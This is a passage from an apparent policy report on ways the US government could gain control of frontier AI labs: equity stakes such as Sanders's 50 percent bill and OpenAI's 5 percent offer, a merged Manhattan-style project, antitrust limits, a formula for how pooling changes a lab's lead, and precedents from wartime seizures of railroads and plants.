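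A long threat of takeover would harm a lab's lead as well as its shareholders. Labs pay their staff partly in shares and raise money by selling more of them. If Norwood's shares lost half their value while Congress debated a takeover, its researchers would have less reason to stay and the lab would have less money for its next model. A government that wanted to keep the lead intact could commit in advance to a price, such as the average share price over the six months before anyone proposed the takeover.

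### Shares instead of seizure

Buying or receiving shares avoids most of these legal problems because the owners agree. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 43 federal deals for stock or rights to buy it during Trump's second term, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The two best-known holdings and the main proposals for AI labs differ greatly in what they offer the government.

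| Holding or proposal | Claim on profits | Right to decide | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 percent of the common stock | No board seat | The government holds the stock at a large gain |
| US Steel golden share | None | One director, and a veto over listed decisions | In force |
| OpenAI's offer | 5 percent, as a gift | None reported | No announced deal |
| Trump's idea of public stakes | Shares in several labs, amount unstated | Unstated | No announced program |
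| Sanders's bill | 50 percent of every class of stock | Half the votes, and as many directors as they can elect | In committee since June |

#### Intel and US Steel

The government took its stake in Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. Most of that money, $5.7 billion, came from grants that Congress had already provided for chipmaking and that Intel had not yet received, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over alleged ties to China.

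The terms gave officials very little formal control. When Intel announced the deal, it said the government had agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. The deal has gone well financially. Mint reported that a rise in Intel's shares took the stake's value to as much as $61 billion before it fell to about $41 billion. Trump has said he should have asked for more.

The US Steel arrangement is almost the reverse. The government obtained its golden share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The government receives no profits, but the president can appoint one director. The company also needs his consent to move its headquarters or jobs abroad, cut its promised investments or close certain plants. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary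 Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use his powers under the agreement, and the company dropped the plan.

A golden share in Norwood could let the government veto training a model above a certain size, releasing it or moving its weights abroad. That would give the government more control over the lead than a tenth of the stock would, at no cost to the Treasury. The veto would be less useful if officials wanted Norwood to do something, such as train a particular model, because they could use it only as a bargaining tool.

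In both deals the government controlled something a company needed. US Steel's buyer needed permission for a foreign takeover, and Intel was waiting for its grants. A well-funded lab with no pending application might refuse. The government would then need other leverage, such as an export license or a data center permit. A lab that gave up shares under that pressure could later argue in court that it had not agreed voluntarily. Mint notes that analysts consider the legal authority for many of these deals untested.

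#### OpenAI's 5 percent and Trump's remarks

Sam Altman first suggested a public stake in OpenAI to the administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. Officials and OpenAI discussed an arrangement in which the company would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing.

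On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that such a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public." Five days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss giving something back, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). On July 2, the Financial Times reported OpenAI's figure of 5 percent. A stake of that size was then worth about $42.6 billion and would be worth almost $20 billion more at November's valuation.

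Administration officials disagreed about where to put the shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them for investment accounts for American children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan such a fund. But Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that none exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

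Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the end of September. They signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security, and the government did not receive shares. When TIME later asked him about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced a deal by early December.

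Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that if six large AI companies each gave the public 5 percent of their stock, those shares would be worth about $800 billion. They think this is too little, partly because Social Security alone will need another $2.6 trillion by 2032 to keep paying full benefits.

The offer would leave OpenAI in charge of training and release, but owning 5 percent of the company could affect how the government regulates it. If delaying a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government's stake would lose about $6 billion. Kalash warns that a state shareholder might be less willing to investigate a lab or enforce the law against it, and that labs may see a small gift of stock as a cheap way to gain political protection. He would put any shares in a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights, away from officials who regulate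 or buy AI. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but the Treasury would still gain when the lab's value rose.

#### Sanders's 50 percent

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as money. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a tax in newly issued stock. A company with 100 shares would have to give the government 100 new ones, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. An investor who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. Whenever the company later issued shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the government an equal number.

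A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and could remove them only for cause. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as it could. These directors could put safety or workers' interests ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

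In a June 1 speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board." His bill might give it more than that. The commission would hold half the votes, and many small shareholders never vote, so in an ordinary listed company it could win nearly every contest and perhaps elect the whole board. Anthropic would be an exception, because an independent trust elects most of its directors through a separate class of stock. The bill would give the commission half of every class, including that one. The trust would hold the other half, so the two would have to compromise or leave seats empty.

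The commission's financial gains would be much less certain than its votes. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. But the fund could not sell its shares, and he expects the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company that loses as much as OpenAI does is unlikely to pay a dividend soon. For some years, the bill would therefore give the public control of the labs but little income from them.

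Sanders has also said that the American people must be able to slow AI down, but his bill makes this harder than necessary by forbidding the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the behavior of competing companies. The commission could vote to delay Norwood's next model, but Norwood would lose its lead unless its rivals had to wait too, and making them wait might violate this ban. American Action Forum objects that the ban would be hard to enforce, since the government's directors at every lab would have the same goals. Congress would do better to allow joint delays for safety and ban coordination on prices.

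Companies would challenge the bill in court. They could argue that the government was taking half their stock without compensation. Half of OpenAI's stock would be worth $625 billion at its November valuation. The government would reply that this is a tax, and courts rarely treat taxes as takings. The companies might have a better argument under the constitutional rule that Congress must divide a direct tax on property among the states by population. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, and the rule does not cover excises, but the size of the tax depends only on who owns the company.

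The courts are unlikely to face these questions soon. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, and the last action listed on BillTrack50 is its referral to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sanders could reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities, but Trump could veto it. Trump has talked about partnership and profits, but he has not endorsed giving a commission half the votes in every large AI company.

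## Merging the labs into one government-directed project

A merged project would pool the American labs' staff, computing power and models under government direction, ending their competition for chips and researchers. That competition could continue if the government instead took a half stake in each lab. Supporters of a merger expect it to widen the country's lead over foreign rivals, but those rivals would keep working while the labs merged.

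### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early forecast of such a merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI, according to Fortune (2025). He expected events to unfold roughly as follows.

1. AI improves in large jumps until scientists, executives and officials agree that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, is close. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, may hasten this.
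2. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI.
3. The leading labs agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. They might form a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power.
4. By 2027 or 2028 the project is under way, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.
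5. AI systems speed up AI research enormously in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

Aschenbrenner thought the researchers probably wouldn't become government employees. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also wanted allies to join: Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their role in making chips.

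Aschenbrenner called a government project inevitable and said the only open questions were when it would start, which allies would join and whether it would be competent. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AI will become essential to military competition but denies that the state must therefore take over the research. Aschenbrenner's own example of the B-29 bomber supports the reply. Boeing developed it for the military while remaining a private company, so a government can get a decisive weapon without merging the firms that might build it.

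No government-directed project merging the labs existed by early December 2026. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, written about 18 months before the end of 2027, lists Aschenbrenner's forecast of such a project as unresolved. It credits him with foreseeing the rise in AI spending. But it marks as wrong his expectation that secret methods would give American labs a durable advantage, because the best open Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

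Washington became much more involved in 2026, as he had predicted. But the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, the June export directive and the voluntary accord in September all left the labs as separate companies. The Pentagon also excluded one of the labs that a merged project would most need. A merger by 2028 would therefore require the government to change direction as well as intervene more.

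### A commission's proposal and a scenario

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. This was the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the effort a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings.

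Neither government contracts nor a DX rating requires a merger. Labs with contracts could go on competing, and giving all of them a DX rating would not determine which one got scarce chips first. The proposal suited the politics of the time, though. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little interest in Congress or the Trump administration in regulating the AI industry.

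*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to design a government-directed project, gave security as the main reason to have one. It claimed that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If so, a merger that began with shared files could make security worse, since a spy in one lab might gain access to the work of all of them.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more gradual route in a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American lab that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In February 2027 the president receives a memo with options ranging from doing nothing to full nationalization. His advisers from the technology industry warn against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs," so he only adds security requirements to the lab's military contract. By May the contract requires clearances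 for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models.

In August, with AI doing most of OpenBrain's research, the White House makes a plan to use the Defense Production Act, if America's lead is in danger, to take the trailing American companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for its Chinese rival. In October, after a leak about a dangerous model, the government amends its contract with OpenBrain to have a committee of officials and company leaders oversee the lab. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive but drop the idea after employees protest.

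The government carries out the merger in one of the scenario's two endings, the one where OpenBrain slows down. The other companies' leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for their computing power. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this cooperation makes the merger legally and politically possible, and that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted.

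That caution is justified. The Defense Production Act no longer allows seizures, so the government could not use it to take a rival's data center and give it to OpenBrain. Officials could try ordering the owners to serve OpenBrain first, but no court has tested an allocation order on that scale. Companies worth more than a trillion dollars each would also be conceding a lot by accepting token payments. Their owners might agree if they received a share of the merged project or thought they were about to lose to OpenBrain anyway.

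### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which officials have compared to the Manhattan Project, is a federal program meant to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 70 organizations have joined its consortium.

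The Genesis Mission resembles a merged project in that competitors contribute to it. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. But Anthropic's pledge is less than two days of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The companies are lending tools to scientists, but they keep their own weights and still decide what to train.

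The money pays for 297 separate projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). National laboratories, universities and companies apply for it in teams. The teams typically keep ownership of what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Judged by absorption, therefore, the Genesis Mission has not taken over any of the labs' lead.

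Congress has also been reluctant to fund the Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for work related to the mission, FedScoop reported. Darío Gil, the official in charge, said that funding limits the mission's impact. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also denied that his office was diverting research money to the program. Running the leading labs would take hundreds of times as much money. Two months of Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, at full capacity, would cost more than the agencies have committed.

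### Antitrust law and voluntary agreements

The Clayton Act, a major American antitrust law, prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be an obvious case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could decline to challenge it, but state governments and private companies can sue on their own. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a state could ask a court to break up a merger of supermarket chains even though the FTC had settled its own case. Only an act of Congress could reliably protect the merger from such suits.

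Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which covers voluntary agreements, could let labs cooperate without merging. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it. Officials then invite companies to negotiate an agreement. Before it takes effect, the attorney general must consult the FTC's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

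A company that acts under the agreement and follows the rules can use this as a defense in an antitrust suit. It has a similar defense against some breach-of-contract suits if it was carrying out the agreement during an emergency.

In June, Trump invoked section 708 of the Defense Production Act for munitions makers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the defense industry, said this would let the companies discuss shortages and "essentially collude" (Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Cadenazzi had been pushing for the measure for nine months, so even a friendly administration may need most of a year to put such a measure in place.

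Labs could begin by agreeing to share information about attacks on their networks and the results of dangerous-capability tests. The agreement could then cover training methods and shared data centers, and finally a joint training run. In *AI 2027*, China's companies go through similar stages. They share ideas at first, and by the end of the year they are sharing weights and dividing tasks among their data centers.

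A lab can refuse to join a voluntary agreement, or join and hold back its best methods, and the leading lab has the most to lose by sharing. Section 708 also probably would not protect a permanent merger, because it was written for agreements between firms that remain separate, as they would in a consortium.

### Shareholders and cloud contracts

In a full merger, the companies' owners have to agree on what each lab is worth. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, the board and a majority of the voting shares must normally approve a merger. At Anthropic, the government would have to persuade both the founders and the trust that elects most of the directors. Alphabet, which owns all of Google DeepMind, would have to sell or lend a division that many of its other products depend on.

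Valuing the labs would be especially hard because their values change quickly. Suppose Norwood and a rival are each worth $1 trillion when they start negotiating, and they agree to split the merged company equally. If Norwood then finishes a model that would raise its value to $1.5 trillion, a fair share would be 60 percent, and its shareholders would have reason to vote against the merger. A joint venture for one training run avoids some of this valuation problem because the companies can license their models to it while their shareholders keep their existing shares.

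Contracts for computing power often forbid the customer to transfer them without the supplier's consent, so a cloud company could demand better terms before consenting. It would be simpler for each lab to keep its contracts and lend its machines to the project. But the labs' bills would continue, so the government would have to decide who pays if those machines stop serving customers. Some suppliers also compete with the labs, such as SpaceXAI, which trains its own Grok models.

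### Who would run the project

Officials could choose among at least four forms, which differ in how much they disturb the leading lab.

| Form | How it works | Who decides on training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | The government owns the site and the models; a contractor employs the staff | A director, under a contract with a department | Researchers must change employers and perhaps move |
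| Industry consortium | The labs stay independent and lend staff and chips to a joint venture | The member companies, within terms the government accepts | Members may keep their best work for themselves |
| Public corporation | Congress creates a state-owned company that buys or leases what it needs | A board appointed under the new law | Congress must pass the law and find the money |
| One prime contractor | The leading lab gets a large contract and the use of its rivals' chips | The leading lab, perhaps with a government committee | The government depends on one company, and the rivals may resist |

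The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. The department has long experience with secret research, and the contractors can hire outside the civil service. But a national laboratory would probably struggle to match the company shares that frontier labs give their employees. A public corporation, such as the federal power company the Tennessee Valley Authority, has a clearer legal identity and can sell its services, but a new one would take the longest to create if Congress had to write its charter from scratch.

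The United States has tried a consortium in a similar industry. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers founded Sematech to catch up with Japan, and the Pentagon paid about half of the consortium's annual budget of roughly $200 million. The members were reluctant to share their most valuable production methods, so Sematech soon concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought. A consortium of labs might likewise do useful work on security and chips while the companies keep their best training methods to themselves.

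Using a prime contractor looks like the best choice if the government's only aim is to preserve the lead. Norwood's team could stay where it is and continue its training run while officials added its rivals' computing power. Most of the disruption would fall on the labs that were behind. *AI 2027* describes something close to this. However, the arrangement leaves one company in a very strong position. To take over Norwood's lead rather than just strengthen the company, the government would need a contract that gives it a real say over training and its own copy of the weights.

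### The arithmetic of the lead

A simple formula shows when a merger would help:

New lead = L − d + g

L is the old lead over the foreign rival, d is the number of months of progress lost in the transfer, and g is the number gained by pooling.

The gain can be estimated from computing power. If Norwood has a share *s* of the pooled total, pooling multiplies its computing power by 1/*s*. Norwood would have reached that level eventually by itself, because it adds chips every year. If its computing power normally grows by a factor of *r* a year, pooling saves it

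g = 12 × ln(1/s) / ln(r)

months. Suppose computing power grows fivefold a year. If Norwood merges with one equally large lab, *s* is one half and the gain is about 5 months. With two equally large labs, *s* is one third and the gain is about 8 months. Faster normal growth makes the gain smaller, since Norwood would soon have had the extra chips anyway.

The table starts from Norwood's lead of six months.

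| Progress lost in the transfer | New lead after merging with one equal lab | New lead after merging with two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 9 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 1 month behind | 2 months |

A merger widens the lead only if the months lost to merging (*d*) are fewer than the months gained (*g*). If Norwood merges with one equal partner and loses nine months, its lead falls from six months to about two. The plan in *AI 2027* would raise OpenBrain's share of world computing power from 20 to 50 percent, so *s* is 20/50, or 0.4. At the same growth rate, the gain would be almost 7 months.

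### How large a project could be

Berg and Ho (2025) wrote *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They estimated that if the United States also spent heavily, a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and about 500 times the largest run known in July 2025.

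This figure comes from two estimates. The first is based on past government spending. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of national output at its peak, and NASA cost 0.8 percent at the peak of the Apollo program. Today those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Spending the larger sum for three years would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second estimate is based on Nvidia's projected American sales and the assumption that a single project gets most of the chips. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which is enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

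The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They also assumed that the government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders and requisition electricity from nearby plants. But the authority to requisition has lapsed, so the project might have to buy that electricity.

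Berg and Ho estimate that the project would be about two years ahead of the normal trend. Pooling would multiply the computing power of the largest American project by four or five, which alone would account for about one of those years. The formula gives a similar gain of 10 to 12 months. These figures are larger than those for Norwood because Berg and Ho assume the project would pool most of the country's AI chips, including many owned by companies other than the labs.

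Their figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because they looked mainly at physical obstacles and assumed ample money and political support. They warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that researchers need time for smaller test runs before safely attempting a huge one. Private spending has also risen faster than Aschenbrenner projected, so extra government money would now add less than it would have in 2025.

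### Why pooling may gain less than the formula predicts

Labs use different chips. Google trains its models on its own processors, Anthropic also uses Amazon's, and others rely mostly on Nvidia's. Software written for one kind may run badly on another until engineers adapt it. If Norwood and an equal rival pool their chips, but only half of the rival's can run Norwood's training software, Norwood has two thirds of the usable total, and the gain falls from 5 months to 3. Similarly, in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, but the merged project can use only 50 percent, because the rest is scattered, busy with critical work or too hard to secure.

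Much of the capacity also serves customers. Norwood uses 40 of its 100 units for training. If it merged with an equal lab and both kept serving their customers, its training capacity would double to 80 units. But if Norwood stopped serving customers, it could use all 100 units for training without merging, and would gain almost 7 months. A government that wanted a quick advance might do better to pay Norwood for the lost sales. Norwood might never win those customers back, but it would avoid the disruption of a merger.

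Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms, which pooling chips does not directly provide. If this is right, the gain from merging with one equal lab is closer to 2.6 months than 5. If the transfer delayed work by nine months, Norwood would then lose its lead and fall slightly behind. The labs would recover part of the difference by sharing methods, especially if each had solved problems that the other had not, but nobody outside the labs knows how much their secrets overlap.

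A foreign government could also merge its own labs. If it gained as much as the United States did, the two gains would cancel out, and the country that managed the transfer better would gain the advantage.

The formula assumes steady growth, so it is least reliable during a fast takeoff. If AI systems do the research and need chips for their experiments, a lab with twice as many chips could pull further ahead every month, and pooling would be worth more than a one-time gain of 5 months. But a month of disruption would also do much more damage. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a government planning to merge the labs should start early, when a delay would do less harm.

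### How much time a merger would cost

A merger could set Norwood back nine months even if it stopped training for only three, while its staff and systems moved. It might then work at half speed for eight months while people waited for clearances and learned each other's software, losing four more months of progress. If departures reduced its output by a fifth for another ten months, it would lose two more. These figures are invented, but none seems extreme, given that a first Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average.

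The closest real precedent suggests that disruption can be moderate in good conditions. Google announced in April 2023 that it would combine its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. The new unit released its first Gemini models in December and the most capable version in February 2024, so the merger did not prevent a major new model within a year. But the two labs already had the same owner and used the same chips, and their staff did not need clearances. Nobody knows how soon Gemini would have appeared without the merger, so the case can't provide a value for *d*, but it suggests that several months is a reasonable minimum when the merging labs have been competitors.

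Staff departures could do more lasting damage. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board soon took him back. Their choice was unusually easy, because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs and many expected to sell shares whose value depended on OpenAI's survival. Still, the episode shows how quickly a lab's staff can act together against a change in control.

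Inflection AI, a smaller American lab, lost most of its staff, including two of its founders, to Microsoft in March 2024. The company survived and kept its existing models, but stopped competing at the frontier and turned to business customers. A government that seized Norwood's weights but lost its researchers could end up in a similar position.

If all the American labs merged, unhappy researchers could not move to a domestic competitor, which might persuade some to stay. Others could retire on their shares, start companies in a different field or go abroad, where they would help the rivals the project was meant to beat. The government could lose fewer researchers by keeping the labs' managers, pay and offices, at least until the first joint model was finished.

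The present lead leaves little room for delay. The scorecard's estimate of three to six months refers to open Chinese models, and Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) also puts open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind. These estimates compare released models, so they may miss progress that labs on either side keep secret. If the true lead is three months, a merger with one equal lab would have to delay work by less than about eight months to preserve any lead, and by less than about five to widen it. If half of progress comes from algorithms, and the labs gain nothing from sharing methods, those limits fall below six and three months.

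## What wartime takeovers of industry show

The nine months of lost progress in the Norwood merger example is a guess, but American governments have taken control of working businesses before. They usually left the managers and workers in place, and most of the businesses kept running. During the Second World War the government also created two industries almost from nothing, atomic weapons and synthetic rubber, and hired private companies to run its plants. The nearest parallel to a frontier lab is from 1919, when the U.S. Navy wanted to keep General Electric's lead in long-distance radio out of British hands.

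### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

President Woodrow Wilson took over most of the country's railroads on December 26, 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, had just proposed two ways to end the congestion on the lines. According to Financial History (2024), the government could suspend most antitrust laws so that the railroads could operate as one organization, or it could take possession of them. A government with several competing AI labs would have a similar choice between letting them cooperate voluntarily and taking them over.

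The railroads were short of more than 114,000 freight cars by the end of 1916, according to Financial History. Once the country was at war, their executives tried to coordinate traffic voluntarily, with limited success. Government agencies then worsened the congestion by marking too much freight as urgent. On one busy section of the Pennsylvania Railroad, priority shipments reportedly made up about 85 percent of the traffic, so the label no longer helped anyone decide what to move first. If several agencies sent Norwood rated orders without consulting each other, the confusion could itself become a reason for a takeover.

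Wilson relied on a clause in an August 1916 Army funding law that let the president take possession of transportation systems in wartime. He made his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, director general of railroads. McAdoo kept most of the railroads' staff and later put a federal manager in charge of each line, usually one of its own executives.

Under the Federal Control Act, which became law in March 1918, a railroad's owners could receive an annual payment of up to its average operating income over the three years ending June 30, 1917 (U.S. Congress, 1918). The government kept anything the railroad earned above that payment and covered any shortfall. For example, if a railroad had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those three years, its owners could receive up to $10 million a year. If they were paid the full amount and the railroad earned $7 million under federal control,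 the Treasury would lose $3 million.

A railroad that could not agree with the government on compensation might still receive up to 90 percent of the estimated amount. Three referees would then assess its claim, and if the two sides still disagreed, either could go to the Court of Claims. The owners therefore received money during the dispute, which would matter to a lab that has to pay for data centers every month.

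The formula would suit a lab badly. If Norwood lost $5 billion in one year and $3 billion in the next, and then earned $14 billion, its average income over the three years would be $2 billion. Its owners would get $2 billion a year even if they had expected to earn $30 billion. A lab that lost money in all three years would get nothing. Congress foresaw a milder version of this problem and let the president negotiate a different sum for a railroad whose recent earnings reflected "undeveloped or abnormal conditions," an exception that every frontier lab would ask for.

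The act also required the government to return each railroad in substantially as good repair as before. That protected the value of the locomotives, but the same rule would not protect an AI lab's lead. If a government returned Norwood's machines and weights in perfect condition after two years, competitors would have trained much better models by then. A similar law for labs would have to settle who trains new models during the takeover and who owns them afterwards.

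McAdoo's administration ordered more than 100,000 railroad cars and 1,930 locomotives for $380 million, according to *U.S. Government Takes Over Control of Nation’s Railroads*. The act let the president order improvements to a railroad and charge the company for them, with interest. On those terms, a government could build a data center that Norwood did not want and charge Norwood for it, and Norwood would have to claim compensation for any loss.

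Freight moved much more easily by the summer of 1918. Unified control probably helped, because officials could send trains by the shortest route whichever company owned the track. But the end of an unusually severe winter also helped. The government still lost more than $1 billion over 26 months, because wages and other costs rose faster than rates.

McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control for five years after the war, and the railroad unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920, with much stricter regulation than before the war. Congress had originally limited federal control to 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. But the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not make peace with Germany until 1921, so that limit would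 have allowed federal control into 1923. A law that allows the government to take over a lab during an AI emergency would need an end date, because no treaty would mark the end of the emergency.

### Plant seizures in the Second World War

In *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, Waxman and Weitzman (2020) count more than four dozen times the government seized companies in labor disputes during the Second World War. Most of the companies produced war materials. Ohly and Laurie, in *Industrialists in Olive Drab*, also describe labor disputes as the reason the War Department intervened. When officials worried about losing production, it was usually because a strike had stopped a plant that otherwise worked well.

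Seizures over bad management were much rarer. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker that was far behind on its deliveries, and put in new managers. Brewster still performed poorly, and the Navy canceled its main contract in 1944. One failure is weak evidence, but there are few wartime successes to suggest that a government could speed up a lab by replacing its leaders.

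#### North American Aviation

In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, workers went on strike at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, which built military aircraft. President Franklin Roosevelt had no statute that clearly covered the case, so he relied on his constitutional powers. On June 9 he ordered the Army to take over the plant, and about 2,500 soldiers cleared the pickets away. An Army officer took formal charge while the company's managers kept running production.

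Officials also threatened to end the strikers' draft exemptions. Most workers returned within days, and they later won a raise. The Army left on July 2.

Robert Jackson, then attorney general, defended the North American seizure. When he later voted against President Truman in the steel case, he said the earlier seizure had been different because the company supplied the government under direct contracts, the strike had broken the union's agreement and national labor leaders had supported the seizure. A lab that supplies the Pentagon would therefore be in a weaker position to resist seizure than the steel companies were. A president would still be unwise to rely on the North American case, because it never reached the Supreme Court.

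The soldiers could restart production because the managers were on their side and anyone could see whether aircraft were leaving the plant. Reluctant work by Norwood's researchers would be much harder to detect.

#### Montgomery Ward

The most famous seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a retailer with 600 stores, 78,000 employees and about two-fifths of the country's mail-order business. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions. In 1943 he refused to renew a contract with the union at the company's main Chicago warehouse or to obey the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime disputes. The workers struck on April 12, 1944, and Roosevelt ordered the seizure on April 25.

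The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize a plant, mine or facility equipped to produce articles that the war effort might need. Avery's lawyers argued that a retailer did not produce anything. Francis Biddle, the attorney general, answered that farmers across the country depended on the company's supplies. He added that the company had requested and received tens of thousands of government ratings, which gave it special access to scarce goods, on the grounds that its business was essential to the war.

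A lab should expect the same answer. If Norwood writes to officials that it needs power connections and chips before other companies because national security depends on its models, those letters will be the government's best evidence when it wants to take control of the lab.

On April 27 soldiers carried Avery out of his office, and newspapers across the country printed the photograph. A Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. According to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018), the Commerce Department ran the company only in name, and Avery could still manage most of its affairs by telephone. The workers returned, the union completed an election, and the government handed the company back on May 9.

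Avery had not changed his mind, and after another strike in December the government seized the company's operations in nine cities and kept them until October 1945. A district court ruled against this second seizure, but an appeals court reversed the ruling, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. The Supreme Court never decided the question, because the government had returned the company by the time the case reached it.

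Interference like Avery's telephone calls would be a much bigger problem at an AI lab. Norwood's engineers can control its training runs from home, so posting soldiers at the front door would achieve little. Officials would need the passwords and the cooperation of the data center's owner. Until they had both, someone loyal to the old managers could lock them out or delete files.

Montgomery Ward also lost its position after the war, but mainly because of Avery's own decisions. He expected a depression and stopped expanding the company, which let its competitor Sears pull ahead. Montgomery Ward closed in 2001.

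#### Making people work

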